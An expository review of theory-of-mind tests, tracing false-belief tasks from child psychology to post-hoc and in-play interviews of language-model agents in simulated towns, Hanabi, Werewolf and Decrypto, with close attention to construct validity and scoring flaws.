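# Post-hoc interviews as tests of theory of mind in large language models: methods and limits of validity

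## Theory of mind, the tests made for children, and what it means to interview a model

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, first in chimpanzees and then, far more extensively, in young children. They usually tell a short story or act out a scene, then ask what someone in it thinks or will do. In the 2020s researchers began to put similar questions to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some studies use a questionnaire, a fixed set of written stories and questions with no prior interaction, while others use a post-hoc interview, in which a model that has just taken part in an interaction such as a game or a negotiation is asked what it or another participant knew, believed or wanted.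 Both methods borrow heavily from child psychology, and its disputes about what a right or wrong answer proves apply to them too.

### Why false belief became the test

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because one can use them to predict what others will do. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched short videotapes of a human actor in a cage who could not reach some bananas because, for instance, they hung too high or a box stood in the way. The trainer then gave her two photographs, one of which showed the solution, and left the room while she chose. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the same problem.

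Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah had grasped what the actor wanted and what he knew, but they admitted that other explanations might fit. They could rule out object matching, since every object appeared in every scene. It was harder to rule out that Sarah was completing a familiar sequence, having met similar problems in her own cage. She might also have picked what she would do in the actor's place. On this "empathy" view, she credits the actor with a purpose but infers nothing about his knowledge. Premack and Woodruff proposed testing this by varying the actor, which should not matter if Sarah only puts herself in his position. Doing so is harmless unless the two differ, when it produces projection, the attribution of one's own preferences or knowledge to another.

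Several commentators on the paper, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, pointed to a more basic gap. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) explains it with an example. Suppose I know there is chocolate in the basket and I see you looking for food. I can correctly predict that you will try the basket without thinking about your mind at all, because I only need to know where the chocolate is. When your beliefs are true, a prediction based on them is the same as one based on the facts. The predictions differ when you are mistaken, so in the false-belief task the experimenter asks what someone thinks or will do when their belief differs from the facts the respondent knows.

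### Maxi's chocolate and Sally's marble

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this reasoning into an experiment for children in 1983. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, give the now classic story. Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The child must say where Maxi will look when he comes back. The child knows that the chocolate is in the drawer, but Maxi did not see the move and should look in the cupboard. Psychologists call this the unexpected-transfer task. PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online catalogue of psychological traits, reproduces Wimmer and Perner's abstract with the results for two such stories. No child aged three to four pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged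 six to nine.

In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the task so that autistic children could follow it, and their version became the standard one. The experimenter introduces two dolls, Sally and Anne, and checks that the child can tell which is which. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne takes the marble and hides it in her own box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. Of 27 typically developing children, 23 said the basket, as did 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome, but only 4 of 20 autistic children did.

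Along with the belief question, experimenters ask where the object really is (the reality question) and where it was at the start (the memory question). The reality question identifies children who give the right answer for the wrong reason. A child who missed the move and thinks the chocolate is still in the cupboard will say that Maxi will look there, and so seems to pass, but is only reporting where the child thinks the chocolate is. The memory question identifies children who fail because they have forgotten the cupboard and can name only the drawer. Forgetting was a minor cause of failure in Wimmer and Perner's experiment, where only about 20% of the four- to six-year-olds who erred could not remember the first location.

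Researchers commonly count only the children who answer the control questions correctly. When Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies, they also left out any condition in which fewer than 60% of the children passed the controls, or in which the experimenters had dropped 40% or more of them, assuming that such a task was unusually hard or the children badly confused. In the remaining conditions, preschoolers' performance rose with age from below chance to above it. With two hiding places, a child who guesses is right half the time. Three-year-olds do worse than that because they name the place where the chocolate is instead of guessing.

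### The Smarties tube

The other standard task uses a misleading container and lets the experimenter ask children about their own past beliefs as well as someone else's. Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987), in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, used a tube of Smarties, a British sweet much like M&M's. In the procedure, as Barreau and Morton (1999) describe it in *Pulling smarties out of a bag*, the experimenter shows the child the tube and asks what is in it, and the child says "Smarties". The experimenter opens the tube to show that it contains pencils, puts them back, closes the lid, and asks what the child thought was in there at first. About 70% of three-year-olds say "pencils", although they said "Smarties" less than ten seconds earlier. They seem to do no better if the experimenter asks what they *said* instead of what they thought.

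For the question about another person, the experimenter asks what somebody who has never looked inside will think the container holds. Wellman and colleagues found no significant difference between children's performance on this question and on the one about their own earlier belief. Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, analyzed 244 conditions from 91 papers and datasets and found that three-year-olds did better on the question about their own earlier belief, while older children did better on the one about the other person. The difference is small, but it is a reason not to treat a score on one question as a score on the other.

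Perner and colleagues tested whether three-year-olds fail false-belief tests because they forget the essential facts, do not know what people normally expect, or misunderstand the question. Younger three-year-olds still had trouble after the experimenters had addressed each possibility as best they could. The researchers concluded that these children lacked a concept and could not yet treat the same statement as both false in fact and true for somebody.

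Barreau and Morton are less sure that children who fail the Smarties test lack only a concept. They distinguish three ways a child could answer correctly. The child might still have the earlier belief in working memory alongside the new one, might retrieve it from storage, or, if it is lost, might reconstruct it by reasoning that anyone would expect Smarties in a Smarties tube. Small changes to the procedure greatly change the result. In experiments they review, children who had "posted" a picture of Smarties into a box before the tube was opened answered correctly 86% of the time. With real Smarties instead of the picture, the figure was 44%, up from 30%, and some of the children insisted while eating the chocolate that they had expected pencils.

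In their own variation, Barreau and Morton tipped the hidden contents of the tube into a bag, put the tube away, and only then revealed that the bag held marbles. Children remembered their belief about the tube better than their belief about the bag. Barreau and Morton explain that putting the tube away closed an episode, so the children stored the belief before the surprise could overwrite it. A child who wrongly answers "what did you think?" may therefore have lost the memory of the belief, rather than lack the concept of belief.

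### Beliefs about beliefs, tactless remarks and white lies

Maxi's story concerns first-order belief, which is what A believes about the world. Second-order belief is what A believes B believes. In one version of the Sally–Anne story, Sally watches through the keyhole as Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box, but Anne does not know that Sally has seen her. The experimenter then asks where Anne thinks Sally will look. The correct answer is the basket, though Sally would actually look in the box. Children can usually answer such questions from about the age of six.

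In a faux pas item, a character unknowingly says something hurtful, such as calling the curtains hideous in front of the friend who has just chosen them. The respondent has to notice that the remark was out of place and that the speaker did not realize this and meant no harm.

Happé (1994) introduced the Strange Stories in *An Advanced Test of Theory of Mind*. These short accounts of everyday situations, in which people say things they do not mean literally, were written to challenge autistic people who already passed simpler tasks. White and colleagues (2009) selected stories about double bluffs, white lies, persuasion and misunderstanding, and paired them with eight control stories about physical events that healthy young adults found about as hard. A low score on only the first set would therefore point to difficulty understanding minds rather than difficulty understanding stories in general.

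### What a score is evidence of

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. The classic account is Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They argued that because an attribute such as anxiety has no agreed measure against which to check a test, psychologists must spell out what their theory of the attribute predicts (which groups should score higher, and which other measures should rise and fall with the score) and check whether the scores match these predictions. If they do not, something is wrong with the test or the theory.

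By this standard, the false-belief task has a mixed record. Bloom and German observe that typical three-year-olds and older autistic children both fail it, even though the three-year-olds are far better at communicating, pretending, and understanding and manipulating what other people do. Even two-year-olds who want a toy from a high shelf are more likely to name it and point if their parent was out of the room when it was put there. This suggests some grasp of who knows what in children too young to pass the Sally–Anne task.

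A test can mislead when respondents fail because of an auxiliary task demand, a difficulty that is not part of the ability being tested, such as length or unusual wording. In the Sally–Anne task, the child must follow two characters, remember two places, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. Bloom and German's best evidence comes from tasks that have the same structure but don't involve beliefs. In the false-photograph task, the experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene, and asks what the picture shows. Three-year-olds fail this too, so their failure on the Sally–Anne task may have nothing to do with understanding minds. Older autistic children pass it but still fail the Sally–Anne task, which suggests that their difficulty does concern belief. Wellman and colleagues reply that easier versions do not eliminate the age trend. In their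 pooled data, performance still rises with age from below chance to above it across the various changes to the task. The improvement with age is real, but it is hard to tell from a single child's failure what caused it.

The opposite error is a right answer for the wrong reason. Some developmental psychologists suspect that children who pass are using a shortcut, a cue or habit that yields the right answer without tracking anyone's mental state. A child might reason that Maxi did not see the move, so he does not know, so he will get it wrong. With only two places to choose from, getting it wrong means going to the cupboard. The answer is correct, but the child has attributed ignorance to Maxi and no particular belief. A true-belief control, in which the character does see the move, can detect this. Some children who pass the false-belief version fail this apparently easier one, as expected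 if they use the shortcut and assume that Maxi stops knowing once he is no longer looking.

Bloom and German argued that passing a false-belief task is informative even when failing one is not, and that it would be big news if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed. The true-belief results weaken that claim for children. It is weaker still for language models because the classic stories, which the best models now pass routinely, appear with their answers throughout the kind of text that models learn from.

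### A respondent that re-reads

A child who answers the Smarties question has lived through the scene, whereas a language model has only its weights and its context to go on. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input text into output text. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they then stay fixed, so neither a game nor an interview changes them. The context is the text that the surrounding software sends with each request, which may include instructions, a story or transcript, and the latest question. From this text, the model computes how likely each possible next fragment is. The software picks one and adds it to the end, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. For the next answer to take account of the exchange, the software must supply the text again.

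Suppose a model has played thirty turns of a bluffing game and a researcher asks what its opponent believed at turn ten. The researcher's program adds the question to the transcript, and the model answers from the whole transcript, much as it could if two strangers had played the game. It has no separate memory of turn ten to consult. (Software often saves intermediate results to avoid reprocessing the same opening text, but those results are computed from the text and add no information.) The model's context also includes turns eleven to thirty, with anything they revealed about the opponent's hand.

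Extra text in the context can give a model something closer to a memory. In these studies, an agent is a language model placed in a role where it receives observations, sends messages and chooses actions. Some agents write notes that the software feeds back to them in later turns. Many recent models also produce a reasoning trace, which is text a model writes for itself before it gives its answer or action. If the trace from turn ten is still in the context, the model can draw on what it wrote about the opponent at the time. Some software discards old traces, however. The model then has only the visible moves and messages to draw on, and any account it gives of its thinking at turn ten is a new reconstruction.

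With a model, the researcher can put each question separately to the same unchanged transcript, ask it a hundred times, or alter one line and see whether the answer changes. Child psychologists can't do this, because a child who has just answered the reality question may answer the belief question differently as a result, and nobody can rerun the scene with the same child in the same state. But the control questions are less informative with a model. Barreau and Morton's three-year-olds had to retrieve or rebuild a belief they had given up when they saw the pencils. If a model wrote down its first guess, the guess is still in the transcript, so a correct report of what it "used to think" may show only that it found the line.

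## How agents are interviewed during and after an interaction, and how answers are scored

To interview an agent, a researcher has to decide when to ask, whether to ask the agent itself or a model that has only read the record, how much of the record to supply, how to word the question, how often to repeat it, and what counts as a right answer. Any of these choices can change the score even when the agent's ability stays the same. An agent will fail a question about a teammate's message if it has lost the message from its context, or if it still has the message but can't work out what the teammate meant.

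### Interviews in a simulated town

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built Smallville, a simulated town much like the video game *The Sims*, and interviewed its twenty-five agents, which all ran on ChatGPT. Each agent began with a paragraph about its job and relationships, then spent two simulated days working, chatting and making plans. This produced more text than the model could take in at once, so the software kept a "memory stream" for each agent, a running list of what it had experienced. Before each action or answer, the software picked out entries that were recent, important and relevant. The stream also included the agent's plans and "reflections", broader conclusions the agent drew from many entries.

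After the second day, the researchers asked the agents five questions in each of five categories. These covered the agent's own character ("Give an introduction of yourself"), its memories ("Who is running for mayor?"), its plans for the next morning, its reaction to a burning breakfast, and its reflections on itself and others. The reflection questions come closest to testing theory of mind. Maria Lopez, for example, was asked what she might give Wolfgang Schulz for his birthday. Without access to her reflections, she answered that she did not know what he liked, despite their many conversations. With access to them, she suggested something related to mathematical music composition.

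A hundred people recruited online judged the answers. Each watched a replay of one agent's life, could look through its memory stream, and ranked five answers to the same question from most to least believable. Four answers came from the agent with all, some, or none of its memory available. The fifth came from a crowdworker who had studied the same replay and answered in character. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with a system that Xbox Live uses to rank players. The full agent scored 29.89. It scored 26.88 without reflections, 25.64 without reflections or plans, and 21.21 without a memory stream. The crowdworkers scored 22.95, and the difference between them and the agent without a memory stream was not statistically significant.

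Believability is a poor measure of correctness. Isabella rightly confirmed that Sam was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who had written *Wealth of Nations*. To catch Isabella's invention, an evaluator would have had to search her memory stream and find no such conversation. The crowdworkers had also seen the record, so their low rating suggests that the rankings reward something besides knowledge, and a short, flat answer can be accurate but rank below a charming one.

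Scoring by subjective judgement is common. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 social simulations that use language models as agents, including Smallville, and found that 15 relied on subjective judgement alone. They were studying whether such simulations resemble human society, not whether one agent understands another. But their objection to subjective scoring applies here too, because an evaluator can find an account of another agent's beliefs convincing when it is false.

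Park and colleagues also asked questions whose answers they could check. At the start, only Isabella knew about her Valentine's Day party and only Sam knew that he was running for mayor. After two days, 13 of the 25 agents said they knew about the party and eight said they knew about Sam's candidacy. For every "yes", the researchers looked for the conversation in which the agent had learned the news, and they always found it. In six of 453 answers about whether they knew of one another, agents invented the acquaintance.

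They described this check only for the "yes" answers. An agent may say "no" because nobody told it, or because the software failed to fetch the right memory. Rajiv Patel had heard about Sam's candidacy but answered that he had not been following the election closely. Tom remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but was not sure there was a party. The counts of 13 and 8 therefore show how many agents could retrieve the news when asked, and more may have heard it.

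### What the agent has in front of it

*Lyfe Agents* (Kaiya, Naim and colleagues, 2023) describes the interview procedure in more detail. Its agents ran on GPT-3.5 in a small 3D town and were designed to talk to people in real time at low cost. Before an interview, the software retrieves the 15 memories most relevant to the first question, and the agent summarizes them. The agent then chats with someone identified only as "the interviewer", and the software updates the agent's memory and summary between questions.

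The first question therefore also selects the evidence the agent has at the start of the interview, so an agent asked first about the murder starts with different evidence from one asked first about the hotel. Later answers can also build on earlier ones, as they can with a child who has just answered the reality question. The software finds relevant memories by comparing numerical representations of their meaning with the question, so it may miss a memory whose relevance has to be inferred, such as an old quarrel over money when the question is "Who killed Ahmed?"

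Kaiya and colleagues tested whether agents could work out who had committed a murder. In their scenario, Francesco had murdered his business rival Ahmed, and Dmitri had seen him flee with a bloody knife. The other agents knew only their own backgrounds and what people told them. After 15 minutes of conversation, the police officer correctly identified Francesco as the murderer more than 60% of the time, even with nine agents in town and several false leads. The researchers also tracked which agents heard Dmitri's testimony, which stored it, and which retrieved it in the interview. Some of it was lost at each step. This tracing distinguishes an agent that never met Dmitri from one that forgot what he said, even when both give the same wrong answer.

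In a harder version, Dmitri saw no knife, only Francesco leaving the hotel late and in a hurry. Interviews before and after the simulation show why a single interview at the end can mislead. Dmitri named Francesco in every interview before the simulation but in only about two thirds of those after it, so the conversations had made him less certain. The later interviews alone would make him look the most successful, because he still named Francesco more often than anyone else did. Aaliyah named Francesco in a third of the earlier interviews and 39% of the later ones, so most of her apparent success did not come from what she heard.

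The researchers asked each question three times because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. In a scenario about school clubs, they also reset the agent between attempts so that it could not repeat its earlier answer. They ran the simulation six times, which gave 18 later interviews per agent. The three interviews from each run share the same history, so the 18 are not independent tests. Repeating the interview within a run shows how consistently an agent gives an answer after a particular series of events. Only the six runs can show how often such events lead to that answer. Larooij and Törnberg found that most studies in their review relied on a single run.

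Open questions also require the researcher to decide what an answer means. Kaiya and colleagues sorted the answers about clubs into "anime club", "soccer club" and "indecisive", and counted an answer as indecisive when the agent said it wanted to join whichever club Yi was in. That is sensible for counting club members, but in a study of theory of mind it would be the most interesting answer, since acting on it requires working out what Yi wants.

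To avoid depending on retrieval, a researcher can give the agent the full transcript, if it fits in the context window. But the agent can then see how things turned out and, if the transcript includes its old reasoning traces, look up what it wrote. The researcher can also give the record to a model that took no part. If that model does as well as the participant, taking part added nothing beyond what the record contains. The comparison is fair only if both receive the same information. From a complete log of a game with hidden cards, the outside model would learn things that none of the players knew, and would have to set them aside to answer a question about what a player believed.

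*Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include several of the Lyfe Agents researchers, used no interviewer. In its much larger simulations, run in the video game Minecraft, agents continually wrote summaries of their impressions of the others. A language model scored the sentiment in these summaries from 0 for hate to 10 for love. In one test, a character called Lila was first affectionate towards an agent, then annoyed, then affectionate again. The scores followed her changes of mood, but not when the researchers removed the part of the software that handles social information. In another test, a chef who was short of food gave more of it to the characters he thought valued him.

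In a simulation with 50 agents, the group compared each character's "true" likeability with how likeable other agents found it. The correlation was 0.81 among characters that at least five others had summarized, and 0.62 without the social software. But a language model produced the "true" score by rating the character's written personality, using the same prompt that scored the summaries. A character described as grumpy might have spent four hours quietly mining, and an agent that judged it by that behaviour would score worse. Any quirk in the scoring model could also affect both ratings and raise the correlation between them.

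The correlation also depends on how many opinions go into each average. It was 0.65 when the researchers included characters with only one observer, and 0.91 when they required at least 11, which left only 18 characters. Averaging cancels out individual mistakes, so the higher figure measures the agents' collective judgement, and a typical agent could be a much worse judge of character.

### Questions during play

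Researchers can also question an agent during the interaction, before it has seen how things turned out. This avoids the problem of hindsight in post-hoc interviews, which is the subject of one of the tests in Decrypto, a code-guessing game for language models. But asking during the interaction can change what happens next. *Project Sid* gives the example of an agent that plays a villager and is asked what it is eating. It answers "a bagel", although it is eating nothing. The answer becomes part of its context, and the agent then behaves as though it had no need to look for food.

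The researchers used this example to explain how errors accumulate, but the same thing could happen in any interview. An agent asked whether Charlie knows what is in Room 5 may realize only then that he might not, and send him a message. Asking the question has then improved the teamwork it was supposed to measure. This is easy to avoid with a language model. The researcher can put the question to a copy of the agent, save the answer, and let the original continue without seeing the question or the answer. If the agent also keeps notes or a memory outside the context, the copy needs its own version of these, or the original will have access to the answer.

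Li, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, questioned agents during play, after every action. Three agents called Alpha, Bravo and Charlie searched five connected rooms for five bombs. Defusing a bomb required using one to three coloured wire cutters in the right order. Each agent held two of the three colours, so some bombs required cooperation. An agent could see only the room it was in. It received regular updates on where its teammates were, but learned what they had seen or done only if they sent a message. Teams had 30 rounds and could score up to 90 points.

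Li and colleagues ran the game with the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The agents' context held only the rules and the two previous rounds, because the models could not take in more. In a third condition, GPT-4 agents also wrote and updated a belief state, a list of what they currently believed about the rooms, bombs, tools and teammates' locations. Each condition was run three times.

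The questions followed the Sally–Anne test in that the agent knows the result of its own action, while a teammate in another room may not. After Alpha had entered Room 5 and looked around, for instance, the researchers asked a first-order question about whether Charlie knew what was in the room. They also asked introspection questions about what Alpha itself knew, and second-order questions about whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew. They asked all three kinds of question about a bomb's colour sequence, a change in its state, and whether someone had just defused one of its stages.

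Alpha's task only partly resembles the Sally-Anne task, in which the child has to say where Sally will look and so has to identify what she falsely believes. Alpha only has to say whether Charlie knows, and it can correctly answer "no" without attributing any particular belief to Charlie. Some children may take the same shortcut in the Maxi task.

Human annotators with access to everything that had happened decided which answers were correct. For each question, they considered whether the teammate had been in the room to see the result, had visited the room before, or had received a message about it. The score was the percentage of correct answers.

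| Type of question | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with a written belief state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection | 79.0% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| First-order | 41.9% | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| Second-order | 11.6% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

GPT-4 also played better than ChatGPT. Its teams scored the full 90 points with and without the belief state, but needed an average of 12.3 rounds with it and 28.3 without. ChatGPT's teams averaged 43 points, not far above the 38 scored by agents acting at random. These are old models, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The design is still worth studying because its difficulties don't depend on the age of the models.

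Much of the apparent improvement in theory of mind that came with the belief state may simply reflect a better record of the game. The annotators judged answers against the whole game, while an agent without a belief state could see only two rounds of it. If Bravo had told everyone about a bomb five rounds earlier, that message was no longer in Alpha's context. The belief state was a list that described the game world and contained nothing about what teammates believed, yet it raised first-order accuracy by 20 percentage points. It also improved introspection by 17 points, although those questions involve nobody else's mind.

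### Why second-order questions came out easier

GPT-4 without a belief state scored four points higher on second-order questions than on first-order ones. This is odd because children master second-order belief years after first-order belief, and knowing whether Charlie is aware that Alpha knows something seems to require more steps than knowing whether Charlie knows it. But the difference is small and Li and colleagues do not give the number of questions, so it could be chance.

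It could also come from the game. Every agent is told where its teammates are. If Alpha is standing in Room 5, Charlie can tell that Alpha knows what is there, so Alpha can answer the second-order question from its own location. To answer the first-order question, Alpha has to work out whether Charlie has ever been to Room 5, what has changed there since, and whether anyone has told Charlie. The second-order question may therefore take less reasoning than the first-order one.

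The wording also differed. Only the second-order questions, supposedly the harder ones, began "Based on the observation and previous history", which reminded GPT-4 to consult the record. To compare the two levels, a researcher would have to include this reminder in both sets of questions or in neither.

A fourth possibility is that GPT-4 tended to answer "yes" whatever the question. Suppose a model says "yes" nine times out of ten, regardless of what happens in the game. If "yes" is the right answer to a share *p* of the questions, its expected accuracy is 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). If *p* were 62% for first-order questions and 68% for second-order ones, the model would score 59.6% and 64.4%, almost exactly GPT-4's results. These shares are hypothetical, since Li and colleagues don't report how often the models said "yes" or how often "yes" was correct, so the example shows only that a model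 could score 60% and 64% without any theory of mind.

ChatGPT's low score of 11.6% points to the same problem. Random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so a model that gets nearly nine in ten wrong must be making a consistent error, perhaps by nearly always giving one answer when the other is nearly always correct. The agents replied in full sentences, so the annotators may also have rejected correct answers that came with bad explanations. Reporting accuracy separately for questions where "yes" is right and those where "no" is right would help to settle this. A model that tracks what its teammates know should do well on both, while one that nearly always gives the same answer will do well on one and badly on the other.

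The columns of the table also describe different tests, because each team's questions came from the games it played. More than a third of ChatGPT's outputs were not valid actions, such as moving to a room with no connecting corridor, compared with 14% for GPT-4 with a belief state. Failed moves lead to confusing situations and therefore confusing questions, which may account for some of ChatGPT's poor score.

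### What does Charlie know about Room 8?

The hardest questions arose when agents spread false information. In one game, Alpha told the team it was moving to Room 8, but it could not get there from where it was. The researchers then asked Alpha whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew what was in Room 8.

According to the annotators' answer key, Alpha does not know what is in Room 8, because it never arrived there. Charlie might think that Alpha knows because of the message, but Charlie can also see where Alpha is and should conclude that Alpha does not know. The person who wrote the answer key lost track of the rooms and switched from Room 8 to Room 5 halfway through the last step.

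GPT-4 with a belief state, acting as Alpha, answered that Charlie was not explicitly aware that Alpha knew the contents of Room 8, but might assume that Alpha would learn them eventually. Li and colleagues counted this as only partly right because the agent did not mention that it had failed to reach the room. But the question assumes that Alpha knows the contents. Since Alpha does not, Charlie cannot be aware that it does, and "no" is correct whatever Charlie believes. Asking whether Charlie *thinks* that Alpha knows would remove the false assumption, but the answer would then depend on how carefully Charlie compares messages with locations, which the annotators could only guess.

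Li and colleagues acknowledge this. Their annotators assumed that agents process information as a rational person would, which is at best an approximation. For example, the annotators would count an agent as informed if it had received a message ten rounds earlier, even if the message had since dropped out of its context. Alpha may therefore do better by predicting what Charlie actually knows, allowing for forgetting, than by matching the annotators' answer about what Charlie ought to know.

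### Using the other player as the answer key

Li and colleagues suggest instead comparing Alpha's answers about Charlie's beliefs with Charlie's own belief state. Charlie's report then becomes the ground truth, the answer against which the researcher scores Alpha's response. Researchers no longer have to assume that Charlie is rational, but the report has to accurately reflect Charlie's beliefs. If Charlie's list contains a bomb that does not exist, Alpha should get credit for predicting the mistake. But if Charlie acts on a belief that differs from the list, it is unclear which of the two Alpha should have predicted.

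Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-HANABI*, built a test on such reports. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outward, so everyone but the owner can see them. Players try to lay down five stacks of cards in ascending order. They can spend tokens to give hints, such as pointing out all of someone's yellow cards, and the recipient has to work out why a teammate chose to give that hint. Each game had five players, and each of 14 models played 30 to 50 games.

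Whenever an agent gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and its prediction of how the recipient would understand it. The recipient wrote down what it took the hint to mean. After the game, a judge model, a language model that grades answers, compared the recipient's interpretation with the hinter's reason for the first-order score and with the hinter's prediction for the second-order score, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Liang and colleagues report both scores out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 84 on first-order questions and 72 on second-order questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 87 and 68, and the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 62 and 21. All 14 models did better on first-order questions.

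These scores measure agreement, which is easier to reach than understanding. If a hinter writes that the hint should help the team play a useful card and the recipient writes the same, the judge may find a good match, though neither has named a card. The statements can also agree because the players reason alike. When copies of one model play together, a recipient can usually identify the reason for a hint by working out why it would have given that hint itself. Premack and Woodruff suspected Sarah of this kind of projection. Pairing the model with a different one that has different habits would better separate projection from understanding.

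The second-order score also depends on the recipient. A hinter loses marks if it reasonably expects the recipient to understand a clear hint but the recipient misreads it. Some of the gap between the two scores may therefore come from recipients' unexpected mistakes.

The question asked during play is part of the game, because the instructions tell recipients to explain why they got the hint and then base their decision on that explanation. An agent that would otherwise have ignored the hint now has to think about it. In the main result, first-order scores had a correlation of 0.76 with game scores, compared with 0.58 for second-order scores. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner matters more for cooperation than predicting how the partner will interpret you. But the first-order correlation may partly reflect the instruction to act on the explanation, as well as the tendency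 of larger, newer models to do better at both the statements and the game. Even with high agreement, the models played Hanabi poorly. The best average game score, achieved by DeepSeek-R1, was 30 out of 100.

A judge model can score hints from hundreds of games, more than people could read, but it makes its own errors. Liang and colleagues note that the quality of the scores depends on how well the judge reasons. Larooij and Törnberg criticize the practice more strongly, and consider it the worst form of validation when a model in effect rates its own believability. The risk is smaller when the judge only compares two written statements, but researchers would still need people to grade a sample of the same statements to learn how often the judge mistakes similar wording for the same idea.

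### Hidden roles and changes of mind

The most reliable ground truth is a fact that the researchers set before the interaction and did not tell the respondent. Annotators then don't have to decide what the correct answer is. In some negotiation studies, this fact is the other side's secret preferences. In the party game Werewolf, it is each player's role. A few players are secretly wolves, and the others must identify them from the discussion.

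Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, had language models play 200 games with two wolves and five villagers. They asked no questions until the games were over, so the questions could not affect the play. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 1,224 messages in which one player cast suspicion on another or directly accused them. On a sample of 150 messages, Claude's labels agreed with those of two human readers 96% of the time.

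For each message, the researchers chose one or two surviving villagers and reconstructed what those villagers could see up to that point. They gave this record to the model they were testing and asked how likely the accuser and the accused were to be wolves, on a scale from −3 for a definite villager to +3 for a definite wolf. Then they showed it the message, along with its earlier answers, and asked how far its view of each player had shifted, again from −3 to +3.

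The respondent thus reads the game as an outsider but has only one player's information, and the record stops before the outcome. The games serve as frozen transcripts, which researchers leave unchanged while they try different questions or respondents. Every model reads the same messages, which avoids the earlier problem that ChatGPT and GPT-4 each created their own test. However, researchers cannot see what a model would have done with its beliefs, because the next move is already in the record.

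Yang and colleagues tested 29 open-weight models, some with reasoning both on and off, making 40 configurations in total. Before the message, every size group rated true wolves as more suspicious than true villagers on average. The difference was 0.8 points for the smallest models and about 1.3 for those with more than ten billion parameters. In a smaller test of six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the difference was 2.0.

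After a direct accusation, the open models became more suspicious of the accused, by 0.98 points on average if the accuser was a villager and 0.74 if the accuser was a wolf. They also became slightly less suspicious of the accuser. If they had trusted the accuser beforehand, their suspicion of the accused rose by about the same amount whichever side the accuser was on (0.94 and 0.96 points). The closed models were more careful. When a wolf made a direct accusation, these models became a little less suspicious of the accused and half a point more suspicious of the accuser. But they still tended to follow accusers they trusted, including wolves.

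Yang and colleagues see this as a failure to weigh a message against the reliability of its source. The hidden roles only partly support that conclusion, because they show whether a player is a wolf, and so whether the model's first belief was true, but not how far a message should have changed that belief. A villager who has good reason to trust someone is right to take that person's accusation seriously, even if the accuser later turns out to be a wolf. The result for distrusted accusers is better evidence, because the model had already judged that the source was probably lying. The smaller open models still became more suspicious of the accused, while open models with at least 30 billion parameters barely changed and the closed models became less suspicious by about half a point.

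The questions also concern what a player is, so a model could answer them without considering what anyone thinks. Accusations make this less likely, since a good response depends on whether the accuser is mistaken or lying. Still, a model could handle many of the messages with a simple rule, such as believing players on its own side, without considering what the accuser knew.

Showing the model its earlier answers may also make it stay close to them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Yang and colleagues could instead have asked for the belief in two separate sessions and subtracted one answer from the other. But the model might have interpreted the whole game differently the second time and given a different answer for reasons unrelated to the accusation. They acknowledge the risk of anchoring and leave the comparison between the two methods to future work.

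## Asking what was believed before the answer was revealed

In the Smarties task, a child sees what is inside a tube and must then report what they believed was in it before it was opened. The child has to understand that their belief changed although the contents did not, which psychologists call representational change. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) builds a version of this task for language models into a word game. It is probably the closest translation of a child interview into an interaction between agents. The models mostly passed under a lenient scoring rule and almost never under a strict one, and both results are hard to interpret.

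### Keywords, hints and an eavesdropper

In the version of the commercial board game Decrypto for language models, Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, such as 1 star, 2 jazz, 3 thunder and 4 plane, which stay the same all game. Each turn, Alice receives a secret code of three different digits, say 2-3-4, and gives a hint for each digit in order, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and an interceptor, Eve, both see the hints and try to work out the code, but Eve doesn't know the keywords. After both have guessed, everyone learns the code, and therefore which digit each hint stood for. If Eve knows that "Zeus" and an earlier hint, "lightning", both stood for 3, she can guess that the next hint about storms will too. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and they win if they survive eight turns.

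Alice's hints must be clear to Bob but obscure to Eve, which helps Bob interpret them. Suppose Alice's hint is "fusion", which fits both "star" and "jazz". If all her earlier hints for "jazz" were about music, Eve would easily connect "fusion" with them, so Alice would probably not use it for "jazz". Bob should therefore favour "star".

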